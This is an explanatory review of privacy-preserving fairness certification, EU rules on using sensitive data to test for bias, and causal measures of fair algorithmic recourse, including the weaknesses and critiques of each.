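Even without counting the advance preparation for multiplication, training takes several orders of magnitude longer than it would without encryption. These times also cover only ten epochs, or 2,560 weight updates on Adult, whereas the accuracy experiments made about 15,000 updates on each dataset. At the measured speed, 15,000 updates would take a little over four hours on Adult and roughly two and a half to three hours on each of the other datasets. That is still practical for a bank that retrains its model a few times a year.

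The accuracy results come from a separate program without encryption, which made it easier to compare fixed-point with floating-point numbers. Across the five datasets and a synthetic one, accuracy stayed within 4 percentage points of the older solver's at every covariance threshold. Two of the datasets provide only weak evidence. German credit has only 200 test cases, so one case changes the accuracy by half a percentage point. In the stop-and-frisk data, about 93% of the labels are positive, and under tight constraints both methods gave everyone the positive label. Such a model is accurate and satisfies impact parity, but it is useless because it doesn't distinguish between people.

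In the hardest case, COMPAS, Kilbertus and colleagues separately constrained seven sensitive attributes, one of which had only ten positive examples in the training data. As they tightened the constraints, the classifier tended to give everyone the negative label. The older solver's classifier did too, but more slowly. This matters because discrimination law usually protects several attributes at once, and some of the groups are small.

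### Limits of the guarantees

The privacy proof assumes that the modeller and regulator follow the protocol and do not collude. If they pooled their shares, they could recover every user's attribute by simple addition, and so could a hacker who broke into both systems. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that the regulator has no incentive to collude, and that guarding against collusion would need more sophisticated protocols. The claim about incentives seems reasonable for a bank's supervisor, but it is less reassuring where a government might want a list of people's religion or ethnicity for itself.

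Encrypting an attribute also does not stop anyone from guessing it. The modeller sees each user's other features during training and may be able to predict race from them fairly well. Users can prevent this by encrypting those features too. The proof covers only what the parties might learn beyond their own inputs and the agreed result, so it doesn't limit what someone might learn from the finished model about the people in the training data.

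Certification has a different weakness, because the covariance, like the sums in the preference paper's constraints, depends on the size of the weights. A classifier with a covariance of 0.2 fails a threshold of 0.05. Dividing its weights by ten reduces the covariance to 0.02, so it passes while making the same decisions. Kilbertus and colleagues encountered this problem in training. Projected gradient descent, one of the methods they tried and rejected, met the constraint by shrinking the weights but left acceptance rates unequal. A modeller could deliberately shrink the weights before applying for a certificate. The regulator could prevent this by fixing the overall size of the weights. The protocol could instead count how many people the model approves in each group, but this would be slower.

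A bank could also get a certificate for one model and then use another. Verification exposes the swap only if somebody challenges a decision on which the two models differ. Suppose the bank rejects 200 people whom the certified model would have accepted, and each has a 1% chance of challenging the decision. The chance that nobody does is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%, so the bank would probably be caught. If the swap affected only 20 people, the bank would escape detection about 82% of the time.

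Even a valid certificate covers only one fairness criterion on one set of users. If later applicants differ from those users, the model may no longer meet the criterion. No one can check whether users reported their sensitive attributes truthfully, because no one else sees those attributes.

### Later research and company use

Weller and seven co-authors returned to certification in Confidential-PROFITT, presented at ICLR in 2023. It trains decision trees with a fair learning algorithm, then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces an auditor that a claim is true without revealing anything else. The proof can show that a tree satisfies impact parity or equalised odds (equal true and false positive rates across groups). The auditor sees neither the tree nor the training data. This protects the company's secrets from the auditor but, unlike *Blind Justice*, does not protect users' attributes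 from the company. *Certified but Private* (2026) develops related methods for neural networks.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) points out that Confidential-PROFITT's proof assumes the company honestly commits to its real training data. A dishonest company can instead forge a dataset that makes its model look fair. One possible fix is for the auditor to sample the data. *Blind Justice* is less exposed to this attack because users send their data to the regulator themselves during certification.

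Weller also co-wrote *Confidential Guardian* (2025), which uses zero-knowledge proofs to help expose institutions that deny people services by making a model seem uncertain about them.

Meta in 2021 and LinkedIn in 2024 used MPC to measure racial disparities. Measuring a disparity is closest to the certification task and requires much less computation than encrypted training.

Many organisations have no data on sensitive attributes. Carolyn Ashurst and Weller surveyed methods for this situation at the EAAMO conference in 2023. CDT (2024), a US digital rights group, lists the main options. An organisation can ask people directly, infer their group from names or other features, or use signals that correlate with group membership without assigning anyone to a group. It can also link its records to another dataset that includes demographics, or search for clusters of people whom the system treats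 differently. MPC does not replace these methods, because somebody has to supply the attribute before a protocol can encrypt it. *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* treats private attributes as one of four situations, alongside missing and partly available attributes. Research on incomplete demographic data is still at an early stage, according to *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025).

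### European law on testing for bias

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so a European bank can compare its treatment of men and women more easily than its treatment of ethnic groups. Kilbertus and colleagues noted in 2018 that a company cannot cite its "legitimate interests" to justify using special-category data, as it can for other data, and often needs people's explicit consent. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020) still found it unclear which exceptions might apply to fairness testing.

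Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 let developers of high-risk AI systems use special-category data to detect and correct bias under strict conditions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced it with a broader Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as developers and users of other AI systems and models. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The recitals describe correcting bias as a "substantial public interest", which is one of the GDPR's grounds for allowing the use of such data.

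The conditions remain demanding:

- The processing must be strictly necessary, and no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can do the job effectively.
- The organisation must use state-of-the-art security and privacy-preserving measures, restrict access to authorised people, and record why it needed the data.
- It must not transmit the data to other parties or let them have access.
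- It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

Before the law passed, the EU's data protection authorities asked for the strict necessity test and a clearly limited scope, the National Law Review reported. Article 4a gives permission to the organisations it newly covers but does not require them to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have that duty, but the Omnibus postponed it to December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

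*Blind Justice* fits some of these conditions well. MPC is the kind of privacy-preserving measure the law requires, and the parties can delete their shares after certification because later challenges require only the hash. The ban on transmitting data is harder to satisfy, because each user sends one share of their attribute to the modeller and the other to the regulator. Article 4a does not specify whether a share counts as special-category data if its holder cannot read it. If such shares do count, the parties may need another legal basis, such as explicit consent.

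A separate European Commission proposal, also called the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR itself and relax Article 9 for the development and use of AI, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*. These changes are not yet law. Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Parliament's own talks had at one point stalled over a split in its largest group, according to the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*.

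## Fairness in what rejected people must do to be accepted

Suppose a credit card company approves everyone with an above-average income, and this rule never makes a mistake. Two groups have the same average income, but incomes in group 0 are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 2 compared with 1 in group 1. The rule satisfies impact parity because it approves half of each group, and equalised odds because it classifies everyone correctly. Yet the average rejected person in group 0 needs 1.60 more income to get a card, compared with 0.80 in group 1.

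Von Kügelgen and colleagues open their paper on the fairness of recourse with this example. Recourse means the changes a rejected person could make to obtain a favourable decision from the same classifier. Earlier researchers had mostly treated unequal recourse as a symptom of unfair predictions. In the card example, the predictions are fair by several standards, but people in one group have to work harder than similar people in the other to be accepted.

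### Why distance misstates effort

The simplest measure of effort is the distance between a person's features and the decision boundary. It assumes that people can change each feature without affecting the others, which is rarely true. Someone who gets a pay rise, for example, will probably save more as well.

A structural causal model represents such links with equations that compute each variable from its direct causes and an unobserved background term. One of the paper's simulations uses three features, which have no names but behave like income, debt and savings:

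$$\text{income} = 0.5A + U_1, \qquad \text{debt} = U_2, \qquad \text{savings} = 0.5(A + \text{income} - \text{debt}) + U_3.$$

Here $A$ is the protected attribute, either −1 or 1, and the background terms $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$ are independent of it and of each other. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose income − debt + savings is at least zero. A woman in group −1 has an income of 0.2, a debt of 0.4 and savings of −0.5, so her score is −0.7 and the bank rejects her. To reach the nearest point on the boundary, she would have to change each feature by about 0.23, which is a distance of about 0.40.

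In a causal model, an action is an intervention that sets the chosen variables to new values and leaves the other equations unchanged. If the woman raises her income by 0.23 and cuts her debt by 0.23, the third equation raises her savings by 0.23 without further effort. She reaches the same point with a total effort of 0.33. If high rents stopped one group from turning income into savings, its members would have to make all three changes themselves, so they would need more effort to cover the same distance as the other group.

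The model also gives the woman's counterfactual twin, the same person as she would have been with a different protected attribute. Her features imply the background terms $U_1 = 0.7$, $U_2 = 0.4$ and $U_3 = 0.1$. Changing $A$ to 1 and recomputing her features from these terms gives the twin an income of 1.2, a debt of 0.4 and savings of 1.0. The twin's score is 1.8, so the bank approves.

### Three measures of unfair recourse

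Gupta, Nokhiz, Roy and Venkatasubramanian proposed the first measure, $\Delta_{\text{dist}}$, in 2019. It is the largest difference between any two groups in the average distance of their rejected members from the boundary. In the card example it is 0.80.

The 2022 paper adds two causal measures. Write $r(v)$ for the cost of the cheapest action that gets person $v$ approved in the causal model, and $\bar{r}_a$ for its average over the rejected members of group $a$. Then

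$$\Delta_{\text{cost}} = \max_{a,a'} |\bar{r}_a - \bar{r}_{a'}|, \qquad \Delta_{\text{ind}} = \max_{v,a} |r(v) - r(v_a)|,$$

where $v_a$ is the twin of $v$ with attribute $a$. $\Delta_{\text{cost}}$ compares group averages, and $\Delta_{\text{ind}}$ is the largest gap between any one person and a twin. An approved twin has a cost of zero, so the gap for the woman above is 0.33.

Equal averages across groups don't guarantee fairness to individuals. Suppose a coin toss determines each person's income. In group 1, heads means a high income and tails a low one, while in group 0 it is the other way round. A bank that approves people with high incomes accepts half of each group, and rejected people in both groups are equally far from approval, so $\Delta_{\text{dist}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{cost}}$ are zero. But every rejected person would have been approved in the other group, because the same toss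 would have given them a high income.

Counterfactual fairness does not guarantee fair recourse either. This criterion, which Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva introduced in 2017, requires the same decision for a person and their twin. The card company meets it, because switching groups doubles or halves the gap between a below-average income and the average without closing it. The twin is also rejected but needs half or twice as much extra income to be accepted. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) highlights this result. The result depends on the classifier giving a plain yes or no. If the company instead gave each applicant a probability of approval that fell with distance from the boundary, the twins' probabilities would differ and the rule would no longer be counterfactually fair.

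Individually fair recourse does, however, require counterfactual fairness, as Ehyaei, Karimi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robustness Implies Fairness in Causal Algorithmic Recourse*. If a rejected person has a counterfactual twin who is approved, only the rejected person has to change anything to be accepted.

One way to bring $\Delta_{\text{ind}}$ to zero is to use only features that the protected attribute does not affect, directly or indirectly. In the bank example, that leaves only debt. A person and their twin then have identical inputs, and any action changes those inputs in the same way. The guarantee also requires that the twins have the same actions open to them at the same cost. It fails if, say, the law bars one group from a job that would have secured the loan.

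### Results on simulated applicants

In the simulation, von Kügelgen and colleagues trained classifiers on 500 applicants generated by the three equations, tested their accuracy on another 3,000, and computed recourse for 50 rejected people from each group.

| Classifier | Accuracy | $\Delta_{\text{dist}}$ | $\Delta_{\text{cost}}$ | $\Delta_{\text{ind}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, all features and the attribute | 89.5% | 0.63 | 0.53 | 2.11 |
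| Logistic regression, all features without the attribute | 89.5% | 0.64 | 0.57 | 2.11 |
| Support vector machine trained to equalise distance | 66.8% | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression, debt only | 67.3% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, debt and true background terms | 89.5% | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0 |

Removing the attribute made almost no difference. Using debt alone made recourse individually fair but lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points. The last classifier replaced income and savings with their background terms $U_1$ and $U_3$, which the attribute does not affect. It apparently achieved individual fairness with no loss of accuracy, although the gap between group averages rose from 0.53 to 0.77.

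Both of those figures are puzzling. Debt and the background terms have the same distribution in the two groups, so the average costs should also match, apart from chance. With 50 people per group, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.18 but is unlikely to produce one of 0.77. The accuracy also looks too high. Switching groups changes the score by 2.5, as it did for the woman and her twin, and a classifier that uses only debt and the background terms can't account for this change. Under the published equations, such a classifier could be right at most about 80% of the time. The experiment probably differed from its description, so it is weak evidence that individual fairness can be achieved without losing accuracy.

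A real bank also could not observe the background terms, so it would have to infer them using each applicant's protected attribute. An income of 0.2 would then count as 0.7 for someone in group −1 and as −0.3 for someone in group 1. This is disparate treatment, as are the separate rules in the preference paper.

### Ninety-two hours a week

For a case study on the Adult income data, the researchers took a causal graph from earlier work and learned the equations from the data. They divided people into eight groups by sex, age (under 38 or not) and nationality (US or not), and computed recourse for ten rejected people from each group and for their twins. The classifier was 78.4% accurate, hardly better than the accuracy of about 76% from always predicting a low income.

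$\Delta_{\text{dist}}$ was 0.89 and $\Delta_{\text{cost}}$ was 33.32. Older non-US women were the worst off on both measures, but the best-off group was older US men by distance and older US women by cost. The average gap between a person and a twin was 24.32, and the largest, $\Delta_{\text{ind}}$, was 61.53.

The largest gap is between an older non-US woman who works 25 hours a week and her counterfactual twin, an older US man. Her lowest-cost route to a favourable prediction is to work 92 hours a week, or about 13 hours every day, at a cost of 67.0, while he only has to go to professional school, at a cost of 5.5.

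These costs seem to be in raw units, since 92 − 25 is 67 and the other costs for longer hours follow the same pattern. One level of education therefore counts as much as one extra hour of work a week, and becoming a doctor or lawyer counts about as much as working six more hours. If a level counted as much as ten weekly hours, the man's cost would be 55 and most of the gap would disappear. The case study does show that the model recommends different actions to otherwise similar people, but the size of the gaps mostly reflects an arbitrary choice of units.

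### Subsidies instead of a different classifier

In the card example, changing the classifier would not help much, because the company would have to approve everybody or nobody to equalise recourse perfectly. Von Kügelgen and colleagues instead suggest changing applicants' circumstances through "societal interventions", such as subsidies or tax breaks for a particular group.

One of their subsidies pays 1.5 to everyone in group 0 whose income is more than 1.5 below average. About 45% of the group's rejected members qualify. The payment never lifts anyone above the average, so no decisions change, but the rejected members' average distance from approval falls from 1.60 to 0.92. This shrinks the gap between the groups from 0.80 to 0.12, the smallest gap that a subsidy of this form can achieve.

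A constraint on the classifier puts the cost on the lender, which may have to offer cards to people it would otherwise reject, whereas taxpayers would presumably pay for a subsidy. Here the subsidy averages 0.34 per member of group 0, including those who receive nothing. The researchers propose simulating various subsidies and choosing the best trade-off between the money spent and the reduction in the gap.

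The average doesn't show some odd individual results. Someone with an income of −1.52 ends up at −0.02, almost at the boundary, while someone at −1.48 gets nothing. Large gaps between twins also remain. A person in group 0 with an income of −6 still needs 4.5 after the subsidy, compared with 3 for their twin in group 1. The paper suggests that individual gaps could guide who receives support in more complex settings, which might avoid some of these problems.

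### When the causal model is wrong

Outside simulations, nobody knows the true equations. Von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot certify the actions recommended in the Adult study would work in reality. In a simulation with nonlinear relationships, they compared the true model with two estimates of it. For ordinary logistic regression, $\Delta_{\text{ind}}$ was 2.41 under the true model, 2.32 under a flexible estimate and 3.77 under a linear one. The estimated values were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and the researchers consider underestimates more worrying.

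A hidden common cause is harder to deal with, because more data may not reveal it. Weller had studied this problem with Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019). They first train a predictor on background terms, which makes it counterfactually fair if those terms are independent. They then suppose that the terms are correlated, refit the causal model and recompute everyone's twin. They measure how unfair the predictor would then be by the average squared difference between the predictions for people and their twins. An optimiser searches for the worst case among all correlations up to a chosen limit, and experts judge whether hidden causes that strong are plausible.

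Kilbertus and colleagues tested this on US law students' grades and on a 2014 survey of National Health Service staff, with race as the protected attribute. In both, unfairness rose quickly at small correlations and then levelled off. It stayed below the figures for two ordinary predictors, but the figures are not directly comparable, because they measured the ordinary predictors by how far their outputs differed from the fair predictor's, not by the difference between people and their twins. They studied predictions rather than recourse, but $\Delta_{\text{ind}}$ depends on the same background terms, so hidden common causes would distort it too.

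*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) calculates the range of answers about counterfactual fairness that the data allow, instead of relying on one model.

### Whether a person's sex or race can be switched

Some critics see a more basic problem than missing data. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that causal models misrepresent what social groups are. A causal model treats sex as a trait that exists on its own and then affects things like career plans. In their view, many of these supposed effects are part of what it means socially to be a woman or a man.

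Hu and Kohler-Hausmann draw an analogy with Catholicism. Belief in the pope's authority is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, rather than an effect of some separate property of being Catholic, so it makes little sense to ask what being Catholic would do if the pope had nothing to do with it. They apply the same reasoning to graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants were admitted. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. A causal diagram treats choice of department as a consequence of sex that researchers can separate from it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in society, and that a debate about discrimination should cover it.

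This objection applies most strongly to $\Delta_{\text{ind}}$, which depends on switching a person's attribute. $\Delta_{\text{cost}}$ compares people as they are, and its causal model only has to predict what happens when someone earns more or pays off a debt. Twins avoid one of the difficulties, because the model changes everything that depends on sex at once, so nobody has to imagine a woman with a man's career plans. But the model still assumes that each person has background terms that would have been the same had they been the other sex, and it is unclear what those terms would represent.

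### Who needs recourse and who can use it

All three measures account for the cost of recourse but not for how many people need it. If a bank rejects 100 people from one group and 1,000 from an equally large one, and every rejected person faces the same cost, then $\Delta_{\text{cost}}$ is zero. In *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025) therefore multiply each group's average cost by its rejection rate. They reanalysed the simulated income, debt and savings data with the classifier trained to equalise distance. Rejected people in the two groups faced similar average costs, but the group with more rejections bore a much larger cost overall.

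They also argue that recourse is especially unfair to people who were qualified all along and have to make up for the classifier's mistake. A group's "social burden" is the average effort recourse takes for its wrongly rejected members, multiplied by the share of its qualified members who are wrongly rejected. To reduce it, they repeatedly retrain the classifier, giving more weight to qualified people for whom recourse takes a lot of effort. This doesn't require sensitive attributes. In one test on Adult, the burden on the worse-off sex fell from 1.29 to 0.79 and accuracy rose slightly, from 81% to 82%. The gap between the sexes grew from 0.04 to 0.21, so fairness got worse by a measure based on gaps, although both sexes were better off. Preferred impact, which depends on whether any group loses, would be closer to their view.

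Ehyaei and colleagues accept greater effort in return for equality. They redefine recourse so that a recommended action must work for the person and for all their twins. In their linear setting, the person and their twins must then all make as much effort as the worst-off among them. If a woman needs 2 units of effort and her male twin needs 1, both now need 2, which removes the gap but doesn't help the woman.

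*Fair Recourse for All* (2026) requires a set of recommended actions to work for similar shares of each group and to give both groups the same number of valid choices. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) examines the effect on fairness of trying to keep recommendations valid when the model changes.

Giving people the same recommendations can still treat them unequally if some cannot follow them. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) let each person rule out features they cannot change. They used simulated loan applicants with four changeable features: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. When applicants could change all four, an exhaustive search found a realistic route to approval for 96% of those rejected. This share fell to 54% when they could change two features and 22% when they could change only one. Ignoring these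 limits could also hide differences between social groups in how much people must change to be approved, which is a problem for the guarantee that requires twins to have the same available actions. Budde and colleagues generated the limits at random because they had no representative data on what real applicants can change.
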